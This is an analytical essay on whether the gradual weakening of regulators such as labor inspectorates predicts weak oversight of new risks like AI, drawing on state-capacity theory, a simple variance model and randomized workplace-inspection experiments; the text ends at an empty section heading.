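# Deregulatory Drift: Does Weakening Existing Regulators Leave a State Unprepared for New Risks?

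## What regulator capacity is and what would count as evidence

A labor inspectorate is a public body whose officials visit workplaces to check that employers obey the law on safety and working conditions. By May 2016, 145 states had ratified an international convention that requires them to maintain one. Suppose one of these states lets its inspectorate shrink for twenty years. It doesn't replace inspectors who retire, and the rules they enforce slowly go out of date. Should we expect that state to also lack people to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) when the need arises?

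A simple argument that weakening existing regulators leaves a state unprepared for new risks is that the same finance ministry funds oversight of both existing and new risks, and the same politicians decide how much each matters. A simple argument against this is that existing regulators' experts often lack the skills that new risks require. An expert on scaffolding, for example, would not have been able to test an AI model anyway.

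"Deregulatory drift" here means the gradual weakening of regulators, as in the example, through cuts, unfilled posts, unenforced rules and outdated rules, whether or not anyone formally repeals anything. The term is a convenient label, not an established theory. Scholars of law, politics and public administration study parts of the process under other names, and they disagree about how much of it is a loss.

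### What a regulator does and what it needs

A safety regulator writes rules (or fills in the details of rules a legislature has passed), inspects the firms that must follow them, investigates accidents and punishes violations. According to the preface of the National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, safety regulation cannot prevent all harmful incidents, so a single accident proves little about the agency in charge.

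The *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947), from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, is a useful list of what a labor inspectorate needs. States that ratify it must hire inspectors on their qualifications alone, train them, and give them jobs that do not depend on changes of government. They must inspect workplaces "as often and as thoroughly as is necessary" and enforce adequate penalties. They must also involve doctors, engineers, electrical specialists and chemists, partly to investigate how new or existing processes and materials affect workers. The convention requires a "sufficient" number of inspectors but gives no figure.

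Regulator capacity is an agency's ability to do the tasks the law assigns to it. Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, focuses on the workforce. In his account, a capable workforce has expertise from both degrees and years in government. The agency can recruit and keep skilled staff, which depends partly on pay, and can organize them into teams so that information reaches the offices that need it. Capacity also depends on money, legal powers and equipment.

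Bednar complains that scholars too often fail to ask, "The capacity to do what?" The Federal Communications Commission can regulate American telecommunications with about 1,500 employees trained in law and telecommunications, while the Postal Service has 330,000 mail carriers to help deliver 162 million pieces of mail a day. Neither workforce could do the other's job, so it makes no sense to ask which agency has more capacity without naming the task. The same goes for a state's "regulatory capacity" in general.

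Capacity also differs from performance. An agency may be able to do something and choose not to, experienced officials may use their knowledge of procedure to stall a policy they dislike, or Congress may forbid the activity. So a drop in fines is not by itself evidence that an agency has lost the ability to impose them.

Capacity also depends on workload. An inspectorate can weaken without losing any inspectors if the workforce it covers grows, so people who compare inspectorates usually measure inspector density, the number of inspectors per 10,000 (or per million) workers.

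An agency's specific capacity is what it has of its own, such as mining engineers in a mine safety agency or model testers in an AI agency. Its general capacity is the pay scales, hiring rules, legal support and budget process it shares with every other agency in the state. Bednar notes that capacity spills over from one task to another, and that Congress and the president often give new programs to existing agencies for that reason. But his point concerns tasks within one agency, and whether anything similar holds between a labor inspectorate and an AI regulator is a separate question.

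### The routes of weakening

Some ways of weakening a regulator change its rules, and the most direct of these is formal repeal. On November 10, 2026, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration published a proposal to roll back its 2024 standard on silica, a rock dust that causes black lung disease in coal miners. The campaigner Radmacher (2026) described the proposal in *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*. Repeal leaves a public record, and three months earlier Northey and Bogardus (2026) had reported in *White House completes review of black lung dust rule* that the White House had finished reviewing the draft.

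Non-enforcement is less visible than a formal proposal, and in this case it came first. In October, Frazier (2026) reported in *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement* that the government had stopped enforcing the new dust rules, although they were still law.

Rules can also become outdated while still in force. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not changed its exposure limits for hazardous substances since May 29, 1971, according to *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor* (2019), by the federal advisory council FACOSH. The limits did not reflect some 40 years of toxicology. OSHA had tried to update them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not shown the new limits to be necessary or feasible, according to *The Problem with Relying Too Much on PELs*, by the health fund LHSFNA.

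Other ways of weakening a regulator affect its staff, most obviously budget cuts. Bednar cites the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, which lost 20 percent of its appropriations and 22 percent of its staff in the decade after 2010. *Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a review of the academic literature, reports the argument that even minor cuts, if repeated, eventually leave a regulator unable to enforce enough to prevent a failure, though it is very hard to say which cut will do so.

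An agency can lose capacity through attrition without any cuts. In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after US federal land, announced that its headquarters would move from Washington to a small city in Colorado. Much of the workforce retired or found other jobs, and the headquarters lost 34 percent of its employees with more than 25 years of experience. If the agency then filled the posts with beginners, a headcount would not show most of the damage.

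Finally, delegation to industry lets regulated firms do part of the regulator's checking themselves. Van der Heijden describes an American salmonella outbreak in 2009 that killed nine people and sickened 700. The rules allowed producers to retest their own food, so a firm could keep testing a contaminated batch until one test came back clean by chance.

Some of these routes harm capacity more than others. Losing inspectors is harder to undo than repealing a rule, because a repeal leaves the inspectors in place and a later government can write the rule again. The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs build their theory on this difference in *Structural Deregulation* (2021). Substantive deregulation weakens particular rules, mostly in the open and subject to challenge in court. Structural deregulation weakens an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation, largely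 out of view. They exclude ordinary changes in policy and enforcement priorities between administrations. Their concept is narrower than deregulatory drift in one respect, because it describes something a president does to agencies, while an inspectorate can also decay without anyone intending it.

Hollowing out is the broader and older idea. A state hollows out when it keeps its formal duties but loses the staff and knowledge to perform them, often because it contracts the work out. The political scientist Rod Rhodes gave the classic account of Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, and a post on the LSE blog notes that the metaphor has since drawn much criticism. Saward (1997), in *In Search of the Hollow Crown*, objected that British governments had chosen to contract out, and that pushing such a program through showed strength at the center. A commentary from Cambridge Judge Business School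 argues instead that outsourcing under austerity deprives the public sector of the capacity to oversee private providers. Both can be right, because Saward is asking whether ministers can impose their will, and ministers may get the contracts they want while the officials who could have checked the contractors leave.

Deregulatory talk is poor evidence of deregulation. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, studied "policy dismantling", which means cutting, reducing or removing existing policy. They followed the European environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly targeted for cuts between 1992 and 2014. Some did shrink, but many stayed the same and some expanded. The study covered only legislation, and dismantling can also happen in enforcement, where politicians have reason to hide it.

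### Three claims

People who worry about deregulatory drift tend to run together three claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. Capacity matters within its own field. Workplaces are safer where the labor inspectorate is stronger.
2. A weakened agency handles a new hazard in its own field badly. An understaffed mine regulator will be slow to notice that the dust has changed.
3. Weakness in one agency predicts weakness in another, including one that does not exist yet. This is carry-over, and the question about AI depends on it.

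The ideal evidence on whether a regulator's capacity matters in its own field is an experiment that inspects some workplaces, chosen at random, and compares their injuries with those at uninspected ones. Without random selection, the comparison can be badly misleading because governments send inspectors where the danger is greatest, so inspections and accidents may rise together even if every inspection helps. Counts of violations are no better, since an inspectorate with half the staff will find fewer violations in equally dangerous workplaces. Researchers need injury records that do not depend on the inspectors. If large, well-run comparisons found no difference in harm, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that capacity matters.

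Evidence about new hazards has to be historical, because nobody can assign a novel danger at random. A fair test would list occasions when a regulator met a hazard its rules were not written to address, measure each agency's capacity before the hazard arrived, and see whether the stronger agencies did better. If strong agencies missed the danger as often as weak ones, that would count against the claim. This is quite possible, because long experience with an old hazard may teach people to look in the wrong place.

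Coal mining shows how easily recent cuts to a regulator can be blamed for harm that began earlier. As the thick seams in Central Appalachia run out, miners cut through more silica-bearing rock, which makes an old hazard worse. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, sets cuts at the mine safety agencies beside a federal finding that 32 percent of the region's veteran underground miners now have black lung, a rate more than 60 percent higher than in 2018. But the disease takes years of exposure to develop, so cuts that began in 2025 can hardly have caused the current rate, though they may well make the next one worse. Failures before 2025 are a more likely cause of the current rate.

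Testing whether weakness carries over from one regulator to others requires data on many agencies in many states over time. The claim would gain support if a decline in one regulator tends to precede weakness in unrelated or newly founded ones. States with shrunken inspectorates but well-staffed new agencies would count against it. A weaker old regulator could even go with a stronger new one, if governments fund the new body by cutting the old one's budget.

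### Selection on the outcome

Most of what the public knows about weak regulators comes from disasters. This is a serious problem for all three claims, because studying only failures means selecting on the outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the error with research on economic growth. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all kept labor under tight control, and concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries. In the larger sample, which included slow growers, it accounted for 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as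 fast-growing ones.

Studies that look only at disasters can't show whether understaffing makes them more likely, just as studies that look only at fast-growing countries can't show whether repression helps growth. Van der Heijden reviewed 38 articles on regulatory failures and found under-resourced regulators in 11, enforcement shortfalls in 18 and a single factor acting alone in only 3. That 11 out of 38 is not a failure rate for underfunded regulators, because the articles leave out the underfunded regulators that had no failure. Definitions can also select for failure. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) defines a regulatory disaster as a catastrophe caused at least in part by a failure of the regulatory regime, so every case that fits the definition includes a regulatory failure, whatever is true of regulators in general.

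After the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, commentators blamed the regulatory agencies' conflicting missions. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan tested that explanation with statistics across agencies and a close study of offshore drilling. According to a reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he concluded that ambiguous goals alone did not cause the failures.

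Disaster inquiries are still useful. Geddes allows that studying a set of failures can explain differences among them, and David Collier and James Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that any charge of bias depends on choosing the right frame of comparison. Investigators with access to memos and witnesses can trace how a vacancy led to a missed inspection, but they cannot tell from that inquiry how often vacancies have that result.

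### Prediction and causation

Even a strong correlation between the capacity of different agencies would not show that weakening one weakens another. A government that distrusts regulation may cut its labor inspectors and also decline to fund AI oversight. The cuts would then be useful for forecasting weak AI oversight without being its cause. Rehiring the inspectors would not improve AI oversight, because the government would still distrust regulation.

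A little algebra makes the size of the effect clearer. Write an agency's capacity as C = G + S, where G is the general capacity that all agencies in the state share and S is the agency's specific capacity. Assume that S varies independently of G and from one agency to the next, and by similar amounts. Then, across states, the correlation between the capacities of any two agencies is

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(S)).

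If general capacity makes up a quarter of the variation, the correlation is 0.25, and the labor inspectorate's capacity accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the AI regulator's. If general capacity makes up three quarters, that figure rises to about 56 percent. In the formula, freezing civil service pay lowers G, which weakens both agencies, while dismissing mining engineers lowers S at only one agency and doesn't affect the AI regulator.

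The assumptions don't hold for real agencies, because politicians favor some fields over others. Bednar faced a similar problem when he asked whether independence from the White House makes agencies more capable. Congress might give more money and independence to the fields it cares about, and the two would then rise together without one causing the other. He therefore controlled for each agency's policy field, age and ideological leaning, and for trends common to all agencies in a given year. A test of carry-over needs similar controls, above all some measure of how much a government wants each kind of oversight, since a government may be hostile to labor inspection but eager to oversee AI.

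## Why weakness in one regulator might or might not spread to others

The theories that bear on whether weakness spreads between regulators come from research on other questions: why American social programs protect people less than they used to, why rich countries collect more tax than poor ones, and why civil servants have secure jobs. Some imply that a state with a decaying labor inspectorate will struggle to staff an AI regulator. Others imply that the two are largely unrelated, or even that one may grow because the other shrinks.

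### Rules that stay fixed

Most American social programs survived the conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s, yet Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that the programs protected people less and less. He called this policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because circumstances change while its rules stay the same. A 1974 pension law, for instance, contained a little-noticed clause that exempted a health plan from state regulation if the employer financed it directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which also let them share less risk with other firms. After that they only had to stop Congress from amending the clause, which they did fairly easily.

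Policy drift is narrower than deregulatory drift because it requires the formal rules to stay in place. The two overlap when a labor inspectorate's staff doesn't grow with the workforce. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives inspectors failing to keep up with population growth as an example of policy drift.

Hacker's account of when drift happens suggests that drift in one field could predict trouble in another. He argues that drift is most likely when two barriers to change are both high. The first is specific to the policy, which may leave officials little room to reinterpret it or may have strong defenders. The second is the political system, which may give opponents many opportunities to block a new law. Every field shares the second barrier, so a legislature too divided to update its chemical exposure limits will probably also be too divided to pass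 an AI law.

But Hacker also describes the opposite case. When a legislature can pass new laws but can't change an old program, reformers build something new next to it, which he calls layering. American conservatives did this when they created tax breaks for private retirement accounts and left the public programs in place. A government could likewise found a well-funded AI agency while its labor inspectorate decays.

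Galvin and Hacker also examine what happens after drift sets in, when the people it hurts look for another place to act, such as the courts or state governments. Congress last revised the main American statute on unions in 1959, and the share of private-sector workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1940s to 6.4 percent in 2018. The courts read the statute as barring states from regulating the same matters, so worker advocates turned to state laws on other matters, such as minimum pay. Galvin and Hacker show that these laws multiplied over the same decades. Weaker federal labor law thus partly led to stronger state employment law, though the new laws did not restore what unions had lost. Galvin and Hacker regard such workarounds as second best, partly because states differ widely in their ability to carry out policy. Their four main cases all involve substantial drift, so they illustrate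 how people respond to it but provide no comparison with fields where legislatures kept the law up to date.

Drift is also difficult to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, point out that a theory about inaction needs strong evidence because inaction is hard to see. They ask researchers to compare outcomes, check how governments implemented any reforms meant to counter the drift, and consider the time frame. For example, suppose a labor inspectorate had the same number of inspectors in 2015 as in 2005 while employment grew by a fifth. That looks like drift, but less so if all the new jobs were in offices, or if a reform passed in 2014 began to add inspectors in 2017.

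Hacker's claim that much drift is deliberate requires further evidence that somebody blocked a realistic update. OSHA's exposure limits come close to meeting this test, because the agency tried to update them and a court stopped it. The lack of an AI law would not meet it if nobody had drafted one.

### Capacities that grow together

Economists have a more formal reason to expect a state's agencies to be strong or weak together. In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) model a government that can invest in legal capacity, meaning the courts and registries that enforce contracts, and fiscal capacity, meaning the ability to collect tax. Its investments in the first period limit what it can do in the second.

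Investments in courts and in tax offices reinforce each other through national income. When courts enforce contracts, entrepreneurs can borrow more against their property, so more money reaches the best projects and the economy produces more income to tax. Suppose better tax offices let the government raise its tax rate from 20 to 30 percent. That brings in another 10 if national income is 100, but another 12 if better courts have already raised it to 120. A government that can tax well also keeps more of the gain from a richer economy, so it has more reason to improve the courts.

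The two capacities also share causes, such as political stability and needs common to all citizens. War is Besley and Persson's main example of such a need. Britain introduced an income tax in its 1798 budget, under the strain of war with France. The United States first taxed incomes in 1861, during its civil war, and founded its tax agency a year later.

Besley, Persson and Dann (2021), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, checked newer data and found that countries with high fiscal capacity still tended to have high legal capacity, and that both went along with a third kind, the ability to provide public goods. According to VoxEU's *state capacity and development clusters*, an algorithm that sorted countries by similarity produced three groups that hardly changed between 1990 and 2016.

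This is good evidence that states have some general, lasting trait, but much weaker evidence about labor inspectors and AI regulators. Besley and colleagues make no causal claim, and their comparison runs from the poorest states to the richest, which differ in almost every institution. The specific mechanism is also hard to apply to regulators. Courts help tax collectors by enlarging the economy, but it is hard to see how a labor inspectorate would make an AI regulator more worthwhile in a similar way. The common causes apply better. Capacity in the 2009 model never wears out, so the model can explain why states build several capacities together, but it doesn't show whether losing one damages the others.

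### Why experts stop learning

Deregulatory drift mostly involves a loss of capacity, and *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) models one way this could happen over civil service careers. It starts from the fact that much of what an official knows, such as an agency's procedures and records, is of little use in any other job. Learning it takes effort now, and the official benefits only if the job lasts and the knowledge affects policy.

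In their model a legislature deals with an official over two periods. It decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may depart from the legislature's preferred policy. The official decides whether to become an expert and later whether to stay. Some officials ("zealots") care about policy, and others ("slackers") care only about pay. Since the private sector pays more in the second period, slackers leave and never bother to learn. A zealot learns if

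gain now + p × (gain later − pay given up) > cost of learning,

where p is the chance of keeping the job. "Gain now" is the benefit of making better-informed decisions at once. "Gain later" is the benefit of staying on as a trusted expert with more discretion, compared with letting a successor decide.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning costs 10, the gain now is 6, the gain later is 12 and the pay given up is 4. An official with a 90 percent chance of keeping the job expects 6 + 0.9 × (12 − 4) = 13.2, which is more than the cost, and learns. If the chance falls to 40 percent, the total is 9.2 and the official does not learn. At this point nobody has lost their job and the payroll is unchanged, but the agency will have fewer experts.

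Gailmard and Patty prove that the legislature will not reward expertise if jobs are insecure enough, pay is far enough below what officials could earn elsewhere, expertise is hard enough to acquire, or officials disagree sharply enough with the legislature about policy. Surprisingly, the same is true if nearly all officials are zealots, because each can then leave the hard work of learning to the next one.

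Some of these conditions apply to the whole state and others to one agency. Governments often set job security and pay for the whole civil service, so removing job protection discourages officials from building expertise in every agency, including any created later. This is the clearest mechanism in these theories for weakness to carry over between agencies. Policy disagreement varies by agency. A president who distrusts environmental officials may take away their discretion and leave officials at another agency alone.

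The argument is weaker for skills in high demand elsewhere, because people will learn those without any promise from the government. Testing AI models is probably such a skill. An AI regulator may have less trouble finding people with the skill than keeping them, since private pay is so much higher.

The model also applies to stable fields. In the model, expertise is worth acquiring only when something is uncertain. If a legislature expects no surprises, both it and the official who would have had to study are better off without the expertise. If the hazard then changes, nobody at the agency will understand it. An agency could therefore handle a new hazard in its own field badly because of a sensible earlier decision rather than neglect.

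Bednar's remark that capacity spills over between tasks suggests that weakness can spread more directly when legislatures give new programs to existing agencies. If a government asks its labor inspectorate to police the AI systems that employers use to manage workers, the inspectorate's shortages immediately affect AI oversight, even if weakness doesn't generally spread across the state. Creating a separate body would avoid this, although the new body may still recruit from the old ones.

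### Presidents build what they care about

The best evidence against weakness spreading from one regulator to others comes from research on how American presidents treat their agencies. In *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, Bednar and Lewis (2023) argue that a president can build an agency's capacity, neglect it or deliberately dismantle it, and that most agencies are neglected. Voters reward policies and punish visible failures, but they hardly notice a better personnel system. A president with four years in office therefore builds capacity only where it benefits the president, mainly in agencies that carry out the president's agenda or share the president's views.

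Most political appointees resign when a new president takes office, and the White House has to choose which posts to fill first. Bednar and Lewis followed 4,491 vacant posts under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden and measured how long each waited for a nominee. At any given moment, posts devoted purely to policy, such as legal affairs and planning, were 59 percent more likely than other posts to receive a nominee, while posts devoted to management, such as finance and personnel, were about a third less likely.

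Agencies close to the president's views also got nominees sooner. Obama took 134 days on average to nominate people to the Environmental Protection Agency and 191 days for the Department of Homeland Security, while Trump took 384 days for the EPA and 250 for Homeland Security. The evidence that presidents favor agencies on their agenda is weaker. In three of four statistical models, posts at these agencies were 27 to 32 percent more likely to get a nominee, but only one of these estimates was precise. In the fourth, the difference was about 6 percent.

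The second test was a 2020 survey, late in Trump's first term, that asked senior federal officials how much effort the White House made to make sure their agency had what it needed. Of the 16,232 people invited, 1,485 completed it. More than half of those who answered the question replied "none" or "little", and about 21 percent replied "a good bit" or "a great deal".

Here, being on the president's agenda helped only some agencies. On a scale from 0 to 4, officials at conservative agencies on the agenda, such as the Navy, reported about 0.6 more support than those at conservative agencies off it. Officials at liberal agencies on the agenda reported about 0.1 less support than those at liberal agencies off it, such as the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum wage law. This difference between conservative and liberal agencies was not statistically significant at the usual threshold,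 but it fits the example of Trump and the Environmental Protection Agency, where presidential attention meant less support.

On this account, a new agency could become strong while old ones decline, if the president cares about the new one. We could then learn little about AI oversight from the number of inspectors at the Labor Department, and much more from the president's opinion of AI oversight. A president can also put AI on the agenda to promote the industry, which, judging by the survey, might do nothing to strengthen its regulator.

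Not all the findings count against carry-over, however. If neglect is normal, most agencies share it. Presidents are slowest to fill the posts that run personnel and finance, which every part of an agency depends on. They therefore seem to neglect general capacity most, while their special favors seem to go to specific capacity.

Presidents may also repair weak agencies. Under Trump and Biden, the agencies whose staff had the lowest reputation for skill were 78 percent more likely than average agencies to get a nominee at any given moment, according to one of two models. If that attention led to improvement, weakness would tend to correct itself. But a survey of officials found no link between an agency's skills and the effort they saw from the White House. Both tests cover only the United States, and neither measures whether the agencies that got more attention became more capable.

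### Crises and repeals

A crisis can strengthen the state as a whole or only one agency. Wars made governments build tax systems that then served every later program. Besley and colleagues raise the possibility that Covid-19 acted on states in the same way, but leave it for later research. A scandal usually concerns one agency. Bednar and Lewis mention that the Obama administration largely neglected the Department of Veterans Affairs until a scandal there in 2014, and there was little reason for that scandal to help other agencies. A frightening AI incident could likewise produce a well-funded AI regulator in a state whose other regulators remain weak, much as governments have rebuilt regulators after disasters in older industries.

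Supporters of deregulation also doubt that shrinking agencies leave a state unprepared, because regulators accumulate obsolete rules that staff must keep enforcing. If an inspectorate of 100 people spends a fifth of its time on paperwork for machines that few factories still use, repealing the rules that require it would free the equivalent of 20 inspectors for newer hazards at no extra cost. A smaller payroll need not mean less capacity either. Bednar and Lewis accept that building capacity sometimes means automation and restructuring, which can reduce both budgets and staff.

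The argument depends on what happens to the 20 inspectors. If the finance ministry takes them away along with the rules, the agency can do its remaining work as well as before, but it has nobody to spare for the new hazard. American agencies must also follow a long procedure to remove a rule, as they do to write one, though Bednar and Lewis think removal often takes less capacity. An agency that has already lost its lawyers and economists may struggle to remove even outdated rules. So the case for deregulation is strongest for an agency that still functions well and keeps its budget.

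### A small model

Most of these theories agree that agencies have something in common. They disagree about how much it matters beside what each agency has of its own, and a small model with invented numbers shows why this decides the usefulness of a forecast. Let X be the capacity of an old agency, such as a labor inspectorate, and Y the capacity of a new one:

X = G + A and Y = G + B.

G is again general capacity, and A and B are the two agencies' specific capacities. They vary independently across states, with a variance of 1 for G and 3 each for A and B. X and Y then each have a variance of 4, a quarter of it from G. By the earlier formula, their correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so X explains about 6 percent of the variation in Y.

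Suppose the three parts follow bell curves. If a state's inspectorate is worse than average, the chance that its new agency is also worse than average is only 58 percent, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The link is still real. If the government freezes pay and G falls by one unit, both agencies lose a full unit, which is half a standard deviation. A cause can have a considerable effect on every state it touches and still be a poor basis for prediction, because so much else differs between states.

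The average capacity of ten old agencies is a better measure of G than the capacity of one, because the agencies' individual differences partly cancel out. That average explains about 19 percent of the variation in Y, and even a perfect measure of G would explain only 25 percent. The rest is due to B, which nobody can learn by studying old agencies.

Each row after the first changes one assumption. In the second row, G dominates. In the third, governments fund one agency partly at the other's expense, so A and B tend to move in opposite directions (a covariance of −1). In the fourth, the new task goes to the old agency and half of that agency's specific capacity is useful for the task, so Y = G + A/2 + B.

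| Assumption | Correlation | Variation in Y that X explains | Chance that Y is below average if X is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific capacity dominates (variances 1 and 3) | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| General capacity dominates (variances 9 and 3) | 0.75 | 56% | 77% |
| Agencies compete for money | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Old agency takes on the new task | 0.57 | 33% | 69% |

In the third row, the old agency's weakness does not predict the new one's, even though the two share G and a pay freeze would hurt both. Finding no correlation is therefore not enough to show that agencies have nothing in common.

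Which row applies depends partly on which states one compares. General capacity (G) varies widely between the poorest and richest countries, so the second row is probably closer to the truth there, and the clusters that Besley and colleagues found are unsurprising. G varies much less among rich democracies, which all have working courts, tax offices and civil services. For them the first row may be closer, in which case a shrinking labor inspectorate would be weak evidence about a government's ability to oversee AI, unless the government gives that job to the inspectorate.

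## Experiments on whether inspections prevent harm

The first claim to test is the modest one that a regulator's capacity matters in its own field. If inspections prevented no injuries, a government could dismiss its inspectors without making anyone less safe, and it would hardly matter whether their weakness spread to other agencies. This claim also has the best evidence, because two American agencies have randomly chosen some of the workplaces they inspect.

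### California's random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have picked but didn't. Each inspected workplace was matched with a control in the same industry and part of the state. If several qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees before the inspection.

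In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that choosing workplaces by lottery solves a second problem, besides inspectors going where the danger is greatest. A workplace that has just had a terrible year will usually have a better one next, whether or not anyone inspects it. Suppose a factory with about 10 injuries a year has 16 in one unlucky year, is inspected, and returns to 10. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the inspection prevented six injuries. A lottery avoids this error because the inspected and uninspected groups contain about the same share of unlucky factories.

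Levine and his coauthors measured injuries by claims on workers' compensation insurance, which inspections give firms no new reason to report differently. They avoided the injury logs that employers must keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to improve them. Better record-keeping can then make inspections appear to increase injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few of them for poor records.

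Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, so the average injury cost about 18 percent less. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

They also checked whether inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 percent of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment grew slightly more at inspected firms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 percent lower to 5.8 percent higher, which makes any sizable job loss unlikely. The interval for sales was wider, from 8.4 percent lower to 8.8 percent higher, so it does not rule out a substantial loss.

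Levine cautioned that the results cover only one state's regulator and only single-site firms with at least 10 employees in dangerous industries. They also exclude inspections prompted by accidents or complaints.

### The federal lottery

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, ran a much larger lottery. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting program ranked workplaces by the injury rates they had reported two years earlier. Each year, the 3,500 or so workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list and about 7,000 more went on a secondary one. Few local offices had enough inspectors to visit every workplace on their list, so each office entered the number it could manage and a computer drew that many at random.

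Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, followed the workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. Over five years, workplaces drawn by the computer had 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone away from work) than workplaces not drawn.

The 3.5 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces drawn and 28 percent of the others, according to Johnson and colleagues. The lottery therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only about 50 percentage points, so doubling the 3.5 percent gives a rough effect of 7 percent per inspection. The researchers' own adjustment gives 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection.

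Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, interpreted it more cautiously. Its report, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, estimates that one inspection prevents 0.8 injuries, a 4 percent reduction, with a p-value of 0.07. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The foundation calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". Its estimate is probably too low because it does not account for the controls that inspectors visited later. The published estimate adds a year of follow-up and is barely statistically significant. Inspections very probably prevent injuries, but the number prevented per visit is uncertain by a factor of three.

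Employers reported these injury counts, unlike the Californian ones, so inspections might have changed the reporting rather than the injuries. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, the effect grew slightly, to 4.0 percent.

Researchers can also study the same program by comparing workplaces just above the cutoff for the primary list with those just below it. Their injury rates were nearly identical, but those above were much more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found that an inspection cut the rate of injuries that led to absence, lighter duties or a transfer by about 20 percent. The effect appeared only in the first year afterward, and mainly in manufacturing. In data from 2007 alone, it was small and could have been due to chance. These results match the lottery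 results on the direction of the effect but not on how long it lasts.

Johnson and colleagues also used the cutoff to test whether the threat of a visit alone makes firms safer. Among workplaces near the cutoff that inspectors never reached, they found no difference in injuries between those at higher and lower risk of a visit. OSHA did not tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived, which may help explain the result. The finding suggests that the benefit comes from actual visits, but it does not show how employers would behave if they learned that inspections had stopped.

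The wider literature also suggests that inspections reduce injuries, though its designs are weaker. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies from Europe and North America and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 percent. Most of the studies were observational, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. Pooling only the two newest, one of which was the federal lottery study, gave an 11 percent lower risk. I would put more weight on the smaller figures, because a lottery avoids crediting inspectors with improvements that would have followed a workplace's run of bad luck anyway.

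### More inspections in Gujarat

In an experiment in India, a large increase in factory inspections had a comparatively small effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with Gujarat's pollution control board, which had too few staff to visit factories as often as the rules required. According to a summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of the 960 heavily polluting plants in the sample got extra inspections. Each was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The board could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

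Under the program, inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit the treated plants and to cite them for violations, as Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper. But the plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more than before.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra inspections were assigned at random rather than by the board. Duflo and colleagues found that when the board chooses, half the plants get less than one visit a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The board also imposes costly penalties almost only on extreme polluters. Most of the extra random visits were to plants that were over the limit but not far enough over it to face such a penalty, so the owners got citations and had little reason to spend money on filters. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the treated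 group cost the plant half as much as one in the control group.

They then built a model of the board's behavior from 10,000 of its dealings with plants. In the model, when the board chooses which plants to inspect, plants cut three times as much pollution as they would under the same number of random inspections, even though the board has poor information about who pollutes. This estimate comes from a simulation and is less certain than the experimental result.

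The American lotteries probably worked better because they drew from workplaces that already had the worst injury records. Workplaces on OSHA's primary list reported injury rates about five times the private-sector average, and inspectors there typically imposed fines even for violations that weren't extreme.

The Gujarat experiment does not show that a regulator can lose inspectors without harm. It added random visits, whereas a budget cut takes away visits that the board chose, which achieve more than random ones. The damage would depend on which visits the board gave up. If it stopped visiting plants it already expected to be fairly clean, pollution might hardly change.

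### What a fall in inspections might cost

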